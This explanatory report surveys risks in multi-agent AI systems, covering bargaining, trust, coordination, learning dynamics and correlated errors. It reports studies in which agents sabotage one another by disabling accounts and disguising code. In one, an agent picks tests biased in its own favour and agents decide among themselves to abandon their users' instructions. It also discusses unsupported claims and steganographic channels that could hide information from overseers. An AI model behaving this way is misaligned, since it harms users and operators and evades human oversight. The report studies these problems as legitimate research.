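The theorem assumes that both sides bargain perfectly, so more capable agents cannot avoid its result by reasoning better. But Hammond and colleagues suggest that AI agents may offer new ways to overcome information asymmetries. For example, if an agent could prove its principal's limit instead of just stating it, the limit would no longer be private in the sense the theorem requires.

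Even when a deal goes through, the better-informed side may take most of the benefit. In a price negotiation described in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a supplier that knows nearly everything about the purchaser's position aims to make only a token concession.

### Why more scepticism is not a general remedy

An agent needs to doubt what others tell it when they may be lying. Anthropic tested this with a listener agent that had to make ten to fifteen decisions, such as which of two routes was faster, without seeing the routes. Four scripted scouts reported to it, and one lied at a fixed rate. The scouts' reports partly overlapped, so a lie would eventually contradict an honest report. Nobody warned the listener that a scout might be unreliable.

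Newer models generally scored closer to an ideal listener that works out who is lying. In the route-choosing task, Mythos 5 kept choosing correctly about 85% of the time as the bad scout lied more often, while the accuracy of Anthropic's Sonnet models fell to 62%.

Making every agent more suspicious would help here but hurt in a hidden-profile task, where the group has to believe a member whose evidence nobody else can confirm. Anthropic concludes that no single level of trust would fix both failures.

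In the warehouse example, suppose each agent gives only partial weight to a fact it hears from one colleague. Once all four have spoken, each agent counts three full points for Southfield. For Northgate, it counts the two points it already knew, plus three discounted points from the others. If the weight is less than a third, those three add up to less than one full point. The group then still picks Southfield, the wrong site, even though every agent has shared everything it knows.

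Now suppose Southfield really is the better site. The agents have the same four common facts but no private ones, and a dishonest colleague invents facts that favor Northgate. If the others trust the colleague's claims fully, three invented facts are enough to mislead them. If they give those claims any weight above a third, six are enough. A weight high enough for the first case therefore fails in this one if the colleague invents enough facts.

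Two other experiments support this. Li and colleagues told one agent in each group of four to argue against the rest. This raised accuracy from 23% to 49% with GPT-4.1 but cut it from 89% to 31% with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had been sharing facts well without help. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* reports that teams tended to average the views of experts and non-experts when they should have deferred to the experts. This averaging also made the teams harder for a hostile agent to mislead.

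Agents need a more specific basis for trust than a general tendency to believe or doubt each other. A listener could compare overlapping reports, but not in a hidden-profile group, where only one agent holds each decisive fact. The listener could still ask to see the document behind a claim or check how reliable the speaker has been, though an agent that has just joined a market has no reputation to lose. Anthropic points out that human institutions such as courts and peer review do this kind of checking, and that agents have no equivalent yet.

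### One coordinator against separate agents

The experiments so far isolate one difficulty at a time. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, studied a more realistic mixture, in which each agent works for a different user and all of them need the same limited resource. They compared a coordinator that served every user with teams in which each user had a separate agent. Some teams could exchange messages and others could not. The study used five models and 77 scenarios in four environments:

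- Between 4 and 16 researchers share a budget for running AI jobs overnight. In one scenario, they want to use 288 million tokens (the units of text that models process) but have only 100 million.
- Four programmers want their changes merged into a shared codebase before a deadline, but there is not enough testing capacity for all of them.
- Urgent patients call a clinic whose calendar is already full. To fit one in, an agent must move a routine appointment, then rebook and notify the patient who had it.
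- Personal assistants arrange a group meal or trip, and one user has a particular request. In one case, a man with coeliac disease asks his colleagues not to spend the shared food budget on expensive gluten-free dishes for him.

The coordinator did better in all four. These are the results for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, with teams that could exchange messages.

| Environment | Measure | Coordinator | Team |
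|---|---|---|---|
| Job budget | Value of finished jobs, as a share of the best possible | 64% | 30% |
| Code merging | Value of merged changes, as a share of the best possible | 92% | 81% |
| Clinic | Urgent patients booked in time, with displaced patients rebooked | 84% | 71% |
| Personal assistants | Groups whose final order or booking honoured the request | 88% | 44% |

Without messages, the job-budget team reached only 7% of the best possible value, and assistants rarely honoured the special request.

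Messages did not always help. In the clinic, silent Opus 5 teams succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 69.5% for talking teams in the same episodes. The clinic's agents could all read shared patient notes and the calendar, so even the silent teams could pass on information.

The clinic experiment also tested the effect of splitting urgent information across calls. Each scenario has an assembled version, in which a patient gives all the urgent information in one call, and a scattered version, in which it arrives over two to five calls. In one scenario, Dennis Ashfold, 77, takes the blood thinner warfarin and has just started an antibiotic that can interact with it, so he needs a blood test the same day. In the assembled version, he explains this himself. In the scattered version, he only asks to move next week's routine test, and 76 minutes later his daughter calls a different agent about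 her inhaler and mentions his antibiotic in passing.

| Model | Coordinator, assembled | Team, assembled | Coordinator, scattered | Team, scattered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 83.3% | 71.1% | 84.6% | 70.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88.7% | 85.2% | 59.6% | 44.8% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 96.8% | 92.8% | 92.6% | 56.9% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 89.9% | 89.6% | 70.2% | 44.9% |
| Qwen3.8-max | 92.1% | 82.5% | 76.3% | 67.9% |

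Scattering the facts widened the gap between coordinator and team by 32 percentage points for GPT-5.6-sol, 25 for GPT-5.6-terra and 11 for Sonnet 5. For Opus 5 and Qwen3.8-max, the gap was already about ten points with assembled facts and hardly changed, so scattered information cannot be the main reason those teams did worse than their coordinators. Most coordinators also did worse when the facts were scattered. They received every fact but had to connect facts from separate calls.

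Often an agent had the facts and still did not act on them. In the scattered version, some agent knew every relevant fact by the end of the morning for 80% of the patients whom Opus 5 teams failed to book. That may sometimes have been too late to help, but for 57% of these patients, the agent handling the patient already knew everything when it last acted. The Opus 5 agents usually booked these patients for a later day instead of moving a routine appointment. Missing information mattered more for Sonnet 5 teams, in which an agent held all the facts at some point for only 47% of the patients they missed.

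Better instructions closed the gap. Paliskara and colleagues told the agents not to offer urgent patients alternatives to a same-day visit, to act on news about a patient even if it came from someone else, and to book before ending the call. Across all 24 clinic scenarios, success rose from 70.5% to 95.3% for Opus 5 teams and from 65.3% to 91.8% for Sonnet 5 teams. Their coordinators scored 84.3% and 74.2%.

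The comparison shows that separate agents can avoid much of the original gap. The coordinators in it did not receive the new instructions, though, so it doesn't show that a team beats an equally well-instructed coordinator.

The personal assistants had a different problem, which was that the agent placing the order often hadn't read the special request. That agent had been sent the request in at least 94% of completed episodes, but it had the message in its working context when it placed the order in only 47% to 67% of them. Paliskara and colleagues reran failed Claude episodes with a check that blocked the order until the agent had read its messages. The agents then honoured the request in 73% of the Opus 5 reruns and 62% of the Sonnet 5 reruns, compared with 46% and 30% in reruns without the check.

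In the job-budget environment, larger teams contained many agents that did nothing. With Sonnet 5, the share of agents that ever acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. Teams also spent tokens on jobs they never finished. Claude teams of four and eight outperformed the coordinator once they had a lead agent instructed to put the most valuable jobs first, but teams of sixteen did not. In the code-merging environment, Opus 5 agents did about as well without a lead once they knew the release manager's priorities.

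These fixes are simple, but each addresses only one kind of failure. A check for unread messages would not help if a clinic agent has read the message and still books the patient for next week. Someone also has to identify the failure and have enough control over the system to apply the fix.

The study's design may exaggerate the coordinator's advantage. During development, the researchers screened clinic scenarios to make sure a Sonnet 5 coordinator could do well in them, but did not screen for team success. They collected 74 of the scenarios, all except those on code merging, into a benchmark called MAMUBench. Running each one once with an Opus 5 team takes about 3.4 billion tokens, which will limit how many researchers can repeat the work.

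A coordinator is not always available either. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* points out that an agent serving several people has to keep each person's information private from the others and handle their conflicting aims. Rival companies may refuse to share a coordinator. Even if they agreed, each could misstate its needs to the coordinator, as a buyer or seller could to Myerson and Satterthwaite's broker. The users in *Worse Together* could not do this because the experimenters wrote their requests.

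### What overseers cannot see

In the scattered version, a supervisor who checked only the agent that took Dennis Ashfold's call would see it handling a polite request to move a routine test. If the daughter's agent renewed her inhaler prescription, it would also appear to have done its job. Someone would have to read the two conversations together to notice anything alarming.

Anderson lists monitorability among the properties that a group can lack even if each member has it. If the two agents belonged to different organisations, it might be nobody's job to compare their conversations, and an investigator would have the same incomplete records after a failure.

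When one operator holds all the records, their volume makes them hard to check. MAMUBench works out to about 46 million tokens per episode. Much of that is probably the same text processed repeatedly, but it is still far more than a person could routinely check.

An overseer cannot rely on the agents' messages alone, because the messages may be wrong. In *Worse Together*, an AI judge found at least one unsupported claim about a person in 58% of episodes with teams of Opus 5 assistants and 53% of episodes with teams of Sonnet 5 assistants. The researchers did not check the judge against human reviewers, so these figures are rough. To catch such a claim, an overseer needs to know what information the agent had at the time.

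Agents may also hide information from overseers in messages that look innocent, a practice called steganography. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* lists the risk that agents could develop such hidden channels without agreeing on a code beforehand. Requiring agents to share more with one another would not solve this problem, and could make it worse if overseers cannot read what the agents share.

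## Why does an agent's environment keep changing when other agents are in it?

Even if agents told one another everything they knew, their knowledge would go out of date as soon as one of them changed its behaviour. An agent learns from training or experience what its actions lead to, but those results depend partly on how other agents respond. If they start responding differently, the same action has different results.

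### Stationary environments and Markov games

An environment is stationary if the probabilities of what follows a given action in a given situation don't change over time. A fair die is stationary because the odds of each number stay the same, even though nobody can predict the next roll. The standard model of a single agent, the Markov decision process, assumes a stationary environment, and so do many proofs that learning works. Q-learning, for example, estimates how much reward each action will eventually bring in each situation. *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (2017) explains that these estimates provably approach the true values if the agent keeps trying every action in every situation, but that such guarantees no longer hold once other agents are learning too.

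A Markov game extends the model to several agents. The world is in some state, all the agents act at once, and their combined actions determine the probability of each next state and the reward each agent gets. Every agent has a policy, which gives the probability that it will take each action in each state. For one of the agents, called *i*, the probability that an action leads to a particular next state is

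Tᵢ(s′ | s, aᵢ) = Σ π₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ | s) × T(s′ | s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ)

- s is the current state and s′ is a possible next state.
- aᵢ is the action agent *i* takes, and a₋ᵢ is a combination of actions by all the other agents.
- T is the true dynamics, which gives the probability of s′ when everyone's actions are known.
- π₋ᵢ is the other agents' policies, which give the probability of each combination a₋ᵢ.
- Σ means adding up over every such combination.
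- Tᵢ is the result, which is all that agent *i* can observe from its own actions.

Agent *i* therefore sees the true dynamics averaged over the other agents' possible actions. Suppose a warehouse robot can go through a narrow doorway unless a second robot is using it. If the second robot uses the doorway 20% of the time, the first gets through on 0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 1 = 80% of its attempts. If the second robot starts a new delivery round and uses the doorway 60% of the time, the first robot's success rate falls to 40%. The first robot's environment has changed, even though the doorway and the robot's own policy are the same.

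If the second robot kept to one policy, even a random one, the first could treat it as part of the building and learn as usual. The difficulty comes from other agents changing their behaviour. When several agents learn at once, each may be adjusting to behaviour that the others have already abandoned.

### Two routes and a crowd of identical agents

Suppose many navigation agents choose between two routes to the same town every morning. Each route takes 10 + 40*x* minutes, where *x* is the share of agents on it. One morning, 30% go north and 70% go south, so the northern route takes 22 minutes and the southern route takes 38.

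The next day, every agent picks the route that was faster the day before. They all go north, which now takes 50 minutes, while the empty southern route would have taken 10. The day after that, they all go south. They keep switching routes together and spend 50 minutes on every trip, although an even split would get everyone there in 30. The northern route was faster on the first morning, but it became slower because every agent chose it.

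Agents that react less strongly can settle into a stable pattern. *The route to chaos in routing games* (Chotibut, Falniowski and colleagues, 2019) analyses a common learning rule called multiplicative weights. After each trip, an agent cuts its preference for each route by a fixed percentage for every minute the route took, then rescales the two preferences so they add up to 100%. The rule gives these results for the two routes above.

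| Day | Share going north, 5% cut per minute | Share going north, 20% cut per minute |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 49% | 94% |
| 3 | 50% | 1% |
| 4 | 50% | 98% |

Their theorem implies that agents on these routes always reach the even split if the cut is below about 9.5% per minute. With a larger cut, they almost always end up alternating forever between two uneven splits.

More traffic lowers the line. With twice as many agents on the same roads, a route takes 10 + 80*x* minutes and the line falls to about 4.9%. The agents with a 5% cut, which used to settle within three days, now swing endlessly between about 36% and 64%. Nobody has changed the agents or the roads, so a trial in lighter traffic would not have revealed these swings.

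If one road is wider than the other, the balanced split is no longer 50–50, and with enough traffic, each road's daily share of it becomes chaotic. The shares never settle into a fixed pattern, and a tiny difference on the first day can lead to a very different sequence later. *Follow-the-Regularized-Leader Routes to Chaos in Routing Games* (2021) extends this result to a wider family of learning rules.

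Averages can hide the problem. Chotibut and colleagues proved that each route's share of traffic, averaged over many days, still equals the balanced split. An overseer who looked only at monthly traffic counts would see two evenly used roads, even though agents with a 20% cut typically took about 49 minutes per trip.

The swings are large because the agents react strongly and in the same way. *Extending the El Farol Bar Game with Partial Observability and Incentive Design* (2026) makes this point about a similar problem, in which people want to visit a bar only when it isn't crowded. If they all predict attendance by the same method, attendance either cycles or leaves capacity unused, while a mixture of methods spreads them out.

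Language-model agents that run on the same model are prone to this kind of crowding. When Anthropic asked agents to manage jobs for a system with limited capacity and gave them no other way to coordinate, the agents set up programs that requested a slot 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs. Sending requests more often helps a single agent get a slot, but it blocks the queue when every agent does it.

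### When learning settles and when it doesn't

Two players can be enough for chaos. Sato, Akiyama and Farmer (2002), in *Chaos in learning a simple two-person game*, studied rock-paper-scissors between players who gradually learn from results. If *xᵢ* is how often a player chooses move *i*, it changes at the rate

*xᵢ* × (payoff of move *i* − the player's average payoff).

Each player uses a move more often when it does better than average. But how well a move does depends on what the opponent is playing, and the opponent is adjusting too. In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, where ties are worth nothing, the players circle around the equilibrium of playing each move a third of the time and never reach it.

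The researchers then changed the game so that one player gained from a tie at the other's expense. This could happen when two broadcasters compete for the same time slot and viewers prefer one of them whenever both show the same kind of programme. With a win worth 1, three of the five starting points they tested led to chaos when a tie was worth 0.25, and four did when it was worth 0.5. Starting points that lead to regular and chaotic play lie so close together that nobody can tell in advance which kind of play an arbitrary one will produce.

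Both players still earn the same on average as they would at equilibrium, though their results vary more from round to round. Behaviour can therefore be unpredictable without lowering anyone's average earnings.

Galla and Farmer (2011), in *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games*, asked whether such cases are rare. They generated two-player games at random, with 50 possible moves for each player. Each player kept a score for every move, discounted old results and chose high-scoring moves more often. Play tended to settle when one player's gain was close to the other's loss and both discounted old results quickly. When the payoffs were less closely opposed and the players discounted old results slowly, play often cycled or became chaotic. A move could be a favourite for a while before its probability fell as low as 10⁻⁷².

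In the most complicated cases, so many things varied at once that a player could not collect enough data to predict what its opponent would do. Galla and Farmer conjecture that some games cannot be learned by any method that relies on past play.

*The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players* (Sanders, Farmer and Galla, 2018) extended the analysis to larger groups. Whether play settles depends on how closely the players' interests align and on how quickly they forget relative to how strongly they react to differences in score.

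| | Fast forgetting or weak reactions | Long memory and strong reactions |
|---|---|---|
| Interests broadly aligned | Play settles at a single equilibrium | Play settles at one of several equilibria, depending on where it starts |
| Interests broadly opposed | Play settles at a single equilibrium | Mostly chaos, with some repeating cycles |

Adding players makes settling harder. In two-player games where one side's gain is exactly the other's loss, even slight forgetting is enough, but with three or more players it isn't. If the players' payoffs are unrelated and each has very many possible moves, play settles only when

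α/β > √(e(*p* − 1)),

where α is the rate of forgetting, β is the strength of reaction (scaled for the size of the game), *p* is the number of players and e is about 2.718. Ten players must therefore forget three times as fast as two, for the same strength of reaction. Sanders and colleagues conclude that chaos and other unsettled behaviour may be the norm in complicated games with many players.

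That conclusion applies to games with random payoffs, but people usually design markets and workplaces to avoid some of these problems. Agents with common interests also tend to settle, though perhaps on a poor equilibrium. Chakraborty, Agarwal and Chakraborty (2023) found in *Replicator-mutator dynamics of Rock-Paper-Scissors game* that even mistakes in learning can sometimes suppress chaos and bring the players to equilibrium.

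A more basic objection is that intelligent agents would not keep using a simple rule that was failing. *Towards a taxonomy of learning dynamics in 2 x 2 games* (2017) finds that chaos is possible even when two players have only two moves each, but notes that real players would probably change how they learn as the game went on. A navigation agent that noticed the daily swap could take the empty road. The swings would shrink if a few agents did this, but if all of them did it at once, they would crowd the other road instead.

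Sato and colleagues suggest that sufficiently sophisticated learners will end up either at equilibrium or in chaos, because other learners can exploit any regular pattern. If they are right, better agents will remove simple cycles, but the resulting behavior could be easier or harder to predict.

### Models whose weights stay fixed

The players in these studies update their strategies after every round. Most language-model agents do not learn in this way, because their weights (the numbers set during training) stay the same while they work. But their behaviour can still change, and when it does, the environment changes for the other agents.

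A model can adapt to what it has read earlier in the same task. *Crowded at the Frontier* (Chong, Khor and Ismady, 2026) gives an example from an experiment in which eleven agents repeatedly chose side A or side B. Each time, agents on the less popular side won a point and the rest lost one. Each agent's prompt listed recent winning sides and its own results. Some agents ran on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and the others on a smaller model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

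A single Pro agent did slightly better than the weaker Flash-Lite agents, although the result was noisy. With two or three Pro agents, the advantage disappeared. With six, the Pro agents did worse than the Flash-Lite agents. An agent can therefore lose its advantage because other agents join, even if its own model stays the same.

Chong and colleagues explain this with a simple calculation. Suppose each weaker agent chooses a favourite side with probability ½ + ε, and each stronger agent chooses the opposite side with probability *q*. The stronger agents win on average only while there are too few of them to make their own side the majority, which means that their share of the group must stay below

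*f*\* = 2ε / (2ε + 2*q* − 1).

If ε is 0.1 and *q* is 0.8, the limit is 25%. Values estimated from the experiment gave a predicted limit of 14%, and the advantage vanished at about 13%. But with only eleven agents, the prediction had a 95% range of 7% to 25%, so the close match is weak evidence for the theory. A control in which agents shared a rule that ignored the crowd produced the same reversal. The Pro agents may therefore have lost because they acted alike, whether or not they had worked out what the others would do.

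The researchers tried to restore the advantage by making identical agents act differently. They gave each agent a private random number that it could use to choose a side, but few choices followed the number, and the advantage did not return.

Memory stored between tasks can also change an agent's behaviour. A purchasing agent may bargain harder with a supplier this month if it has a note that the supplier delivered late last month. Software around the model can change the agent's behaviour too, by adjusting how the agent uses the model's output.

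In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, Johnson (2026) tested seven agents built on small, old language models that competed for a limited resource. Each model forecast demand, and software outside the model adjusted how far the agent followed the forecast. When the resource could serve most of the agents, those that used a mix of models and learned from results almost never overloaded it. When it could serve fewer than half, they overloaded it more often than very simple agents did.

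Johnson concludes that simple, identical agents are better when a resource is scarce. But the simple agents had an advantage because each flipped a coin weighted by the resource's capacity divided by the number of agents, while the language-model agents knew neither figure. The result is therefore stronger evidence for making independent choices tuned to capacity than for intelligence being harmful.

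Model updates can change many agents on the same day. Anthropic had groups of up to 80 agents build a computer game together, each group running on one model. In the largest groups, agents on two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, proposed 876 and 980 code changes but left most unfinished. Agents on Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview got most of their changes accepted, mainly by staying out of one another's files. Agents on Sonnet 5 also got most of their changes accepted, but they worked on shared files. An agent that had learned to work with colleagues on one of these models would have to adjust if an update moved those colleagues to another.

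Finally, a population of agents can change even if no agent ever learns, because people choose which agents to keep using. Biologists model evolution with an equation of the same form as the one for the rock-paper-scissors players. In their version, *xᵢ* is the share of the population that always behaves in way *i*, and types that do better than average become more common.

Suppose the restaurant assistants from earlier are of two kinds. Greedy ones reserve every table in town and get their users a good dinner 90% of the time, while modest ones reserve a single table and succeed 60% of the time. If each kind's number of users is multiplied every month by a factor proportional to its success rate, the ratio of greedy to modest assistants rises by a factor of 0.9 ÷ 0.6 = 1.5 a month. Greedy assistants that start as 1% of the total become the majority within 12 months, although no assistant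 has changed and no developer intended it.

In reality, the success rates would fall as greedy assistants became common, and restaurants might start charging deposits. How far the greedy type spreads depends on how quickly others respond. Agents may also copy bad behavior from one another, without users selecting for it.

### Three agents with incompatible tasks

Anthropic's experiment with conflicting instructions shows how far agents can adapt within a single task. Three agents running on the same model each had their own virtual machine, a simulated computer. Each had to convert the same Python program, on a fourth machine, into a different programming language from the others, so they could not all succeed. None of them knew about the others at the start. Anthropic based the set-up on behaviour it had seen in real use and ran it 120 times for each model, for four hours each time.

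An agent working alone on this task would have a stationary environment, because any program it installed would stay installed. Here, the other agents kept replacing its program. With every model tested, the agents soon assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage one another's work. They disabled one another's accounts, wrote programs that repeatedly shut down competing ones, and disguised their own code as another agent's. Each countermeasure changed what would work for the other two agents, which then looked for new countermeasures.

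Anthropic sorted the endings into three types, in which one agent locked the others out, all but one gave up, or all three agreed on a truce. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 either ended by force or never settled, while most runs with Opus 4.8 and the two Mythos models settled within two hours. Mythos 5, the strongest model tested, reached a truce in 98% of its runs.

Anthropic found that more capable models were not reliably more cooperative, although the 98% figure suggests that they are. Agents on the Mythos models often locked the others out before agreeing to a truce, and their greater skill let them use force sooner. Anthropic classified each run by how it ended, so a lockout followed by a truce counts as a truce. On a company's real server, the damage done before the truce would matter too.

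The experiment doesn't show how often agents would fight in ordinary work, because the tasks made a clash unavoidable. In many of the runs that ended well, the agents recognised that the others had conflicting instructions rather than hostile intentions. They then removed their harmful code, agreed on a truce and asked a human to step in. This suggests that telling each agent about the others at the start, which takes little effort, might prevent much of the fighting.

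However, a truce is not always good for users. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents held a contest to see which version of the program performed best. In one run, the agent programming in Rust looked for tests that would seem neutral but probably favour Rust. The other two agents accepted defeat and abandoned their users' instructions, so the agents decided among themselves which user would get the program requested.

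## Do more agents correct errors or multiply them?

Several agents correct errors if they tend to fail on different cases and something compares their answers. They multiply errors if each one builds on the last one's work without checking it. If they all make the same mistake, adding agents changes very little.

### The case for using several agents

A second agent can repeat or review the first one's work and catch mistakes in it. Agents can also specialise, so that each works with the instructions, tools and records for one part of a job.

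Dividing a job also limits what any one agent can do. If one agent prepares payments and another releases them, neither can move money alone, though the protection is weaker if the same forged invoice fools both. Agents that share a job have to communicate, usually in ordinary language, so people can read reasoning that might otherwise stay inside one model. People could lose that benefit if future agents exchange their internal activity directly instead of writing text, which Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) note in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* could save time.

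Anthropic tested how well agents cooperate when searching for security flaws in 15 open-source software projects. It gave 45 agents a shared forum and had them review one another's findings, while a separate agent decided which flaws were real and new. Running on Mythos Preview, the group found 266 flaws, compared with 21 for agents that worked independently.

The comparison favours the cooperating agents, which used 27 million tokens while the independent agents used 6.5 million. About half of the flaws they found were also outside the directories that Anthropic had told the independent agents to search. Inside those directories, the two methods found similar numbers of flaws per token. But the cooperating agents built their own tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw. Only 12 flaws turned up in both searches, so using both methods would have found 275.

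These agents did not rely on one another's results, so a flaw that one agent missed did not harm the others' work. In many jobs, though, an agent starts from another agent's output, including any mistakes in it.

### Votes and chains

Suppose five agents answer the same yes-or-no question, each is wrong 10% of the time, and the majority decides. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong only when at least three agents happen to be wrong at once. The probability of that is

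10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.9%.

If the agents always err together, the majority is wrong 10% of the time, the same as a single agent. If they all give the same answer in half of cases and answer independently in the other half, the majority is wrong about 5.4% of the time.

More voters would hardly improve that last figure. Even with a thousand agents, the half of cases in which they all give the same answer would still produce errors 5% of the time. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (Li and Hai, 2026) shows that shared errors put a similar lower limit on the error rate in a more general model. In the paper's analysis of 174,384 votes by 28 language models, setting the number of votes needed for approval by how serious each kind of mistake is, instead of always using a simple majority, cut the expected loss by about 16%.

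Errors accumulate when agents work in a chain. If a job has ten steps, each done correctly 95% of the time, and nobody corrects earlier mistakes, it succeeds only 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60% of the time. One agent with the same reliability per step would also succeed 60% of the time. Splitting the job among ten agents lowers the success rate only if the handovers lose information or add steps.

Voting can make a chain of agents more reliable, for example by having agents at each step keep answering until one answer is three votes ahead. Each agent is 19 times as likely to be right as wrong, so with two possible answers and independent errors, the wrong answer wins with probability 1/(1 + 19³), or about 1 in 6,860. The ten-step job then succeeds 99.85% of the time and needs slightly more than three answers per step on average.

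*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) applied this idea to the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of discs between pegs one at a time. With 20 discs, the puzzle takes at least 1,048,575 moves. Agents that got each move right 99.9999% of the time would have only about a 35% chance of finishing without a mistake. The researchers made every move a separate task, had agents vote on it, and completed the puzzle with no errors. A few moves needed many rounds of voting, but the agents' errors varied enough for the right answer to win each time.

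The puzzle is unusually well suited to voting because it divides into tiny steps that each have one right answer. Discussion between agents is harder to analyse. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) points out that messages in a debate can be persuasive and confidently wrong. An agent that reads such a message may adopt the mistake, and then its vote is no longer independent.

### How often models make the same mistakes

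Different models make the same errors much more often than they would by chance. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. Some of this overlap is expected because some wrong answers are more plausible than others.

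Models from the same developer agreed on wrong answers more often. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. Better models may therefore make fewer errors but share a larger proportion of them.

The same researchers simulated a job market in which each of 20 firms interviews the quarter of applicants it ranks highest. If the firms ranked people at random, only about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Not all of those rejections are errors, because firms that judged applicants well would also agree about who was unsuitable. But when one model underrates an applicant, other firms' models are more likely to do the same, so applying to many firms helps that applicant less than it would if the models erred independently.

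Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much independent information a panel of models provides. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The effective number of independent votes is

*n* = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ),

where *k* is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, this gives 2.2 votes. No number of similar judges could provide more than about 2.6.

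The panel of nine judges was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member was right 71.8% of the time. On two other sets of questions, the best member beat the panel. Even when all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never be unanimously wrong. "Wrong" means disagreeing with most of 100 human readers. Many of the sentences were ambiguous, but ambiguity does not explain the result, because the panel's nine votes were also worth only about two independent votes on a test with definite answers.

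Panels still have some value because they protect against choosing a poor judge. The average judge in Kohli's main test was right only 67.5% of the time, and an operator may not know in advance which judge is best.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a vote among 15 models scored 84.3% on questions about Colombian law, while the best single model scored 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model gave the right answer. But the models that answered wrongly usually chose the same wrong answer, so they often outvoted the models that were right.

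Knowing how often each pair of agents fails together is not enough to predict how a larger group will do. For example, two groups of three agents might face four equally common types of question.

| Type of question | Agents that are wrong in group A | Agents that are wrong in group B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | All three |
| 2 | First and second | Third |
| 3 | First and third | Second |
| 4 | Second and third | First |

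In both groups, each agent is wrong on half the questions and any two agents are both wrong on a quarter of them, so testing agents individually or in pairs could not distinguish the groups. Yet the majority is wrong on 75% of questions in group A and 25% in group B.

In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 maths problems and found that all of them failed the same 17. That is 5.2% of the problems, about two and a half times the share predicted from the correlations between pairs of models. A system that chooses among the models' answers, by voting or any other method, cannot get those problems right. The estimate rests on few problems, and mistakes in the answer key would also make every model appear to fail together.

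Mixing models from different developers is an obvious remedy, but it helps less than one might expect. Suppose one agent checks another's claims, and they wrongly accept false claims at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂. If the correlation between their errors is ρ, both accept a false claim with probability

*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

If two agents each accept 20% of false claims and their errors have a correlation of 0.36, 9.8% of false claims will be accepted by both. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2%, while halving both error rates and leaving the correlation at 0.36 reduces it to 4.2%.

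*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) reports a similar pattern in 15 models, based on simple classifiers that read each model's internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of classifier, mixed pairs did slightly worse than pairs from one family. Choosing an accurate checker is therefore usually more useful than choosing one from a different family.

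Choosing models by their measured differences works better than choosing them by developer. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compared groups selected for predicted diversity with groups of similar ability. The diverse groups gave fewer wrong answers on all ten benchmarks. On one broad test of knowledge, they gave 9.0 wrong answers per 100 questions, compared with 9.9 for the other groups. The improvement is small, but it shows that shared failures are partly predictable.

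It can also help to examine the reasoning behind competing answers instead of counting how many agents reached each one, as *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) proposes. A lone agent with a sound argument can then prevail over a majority that shares a bias.

Most of these results come from exam-style questions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that agents with the same base model or tools may fail together, but finds only limited evidence of this in deployed systems so far.

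### When identical agents make the same choice

Agents can also act alike when no answer is right or wrong. In an early version of Anthropic's game-building experiment, 30 agents on the same model started work at the same time. Eighteen of them named their branch, a separate line of work in the shared code, "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission".

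A duplicate name is easy to change, but several agents requesting the same limited resource can block it, as in the job queue described earlier. Voting would not have helped there because the agents had no factual error to correct and needed instead to take turns.

Giving agents a forum where they can agree on rules for sharing, as Anthropic suggests, may not be enough. When Anthropic asked a group of agents to build something impressive, over half chose one of two kinds of program, and those with similar projects ran into similar problems even though they could talk to one another.

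Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more, because they will have different histories and will not all run on Claude. It still expects them to behave more alike than people would in the same situation. This similarity helps testers, who can learn what most of the agents will try by watching one. Testers still have to work out what happens when all the agents try it, as the queue example shows.

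### How predictable is a team's performance?

Kim, Gu and colleagues ran the most systematic test of when teams help, covering 260 combinations of model, team design and task. They used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, all released by 2025, and gave single agents and teams the same total computing budget.

| Design | How it works | Average success rate | Error amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
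| Single agent | One agent does everything | 46.6% | 1.0 |
| Independent | Agents work apart, and their answers are joined without comparison | 37.0% | 17.2 |
| Decentralised | Agents debate until they agree | 47.7% | 7.8 |
| Centralised | A lead agent assigns tasks and checks results | 46.3% | 4.4 |
| Hybrid | A lead agent directs the others, who can also message one another | 45.2% | 5.1 |

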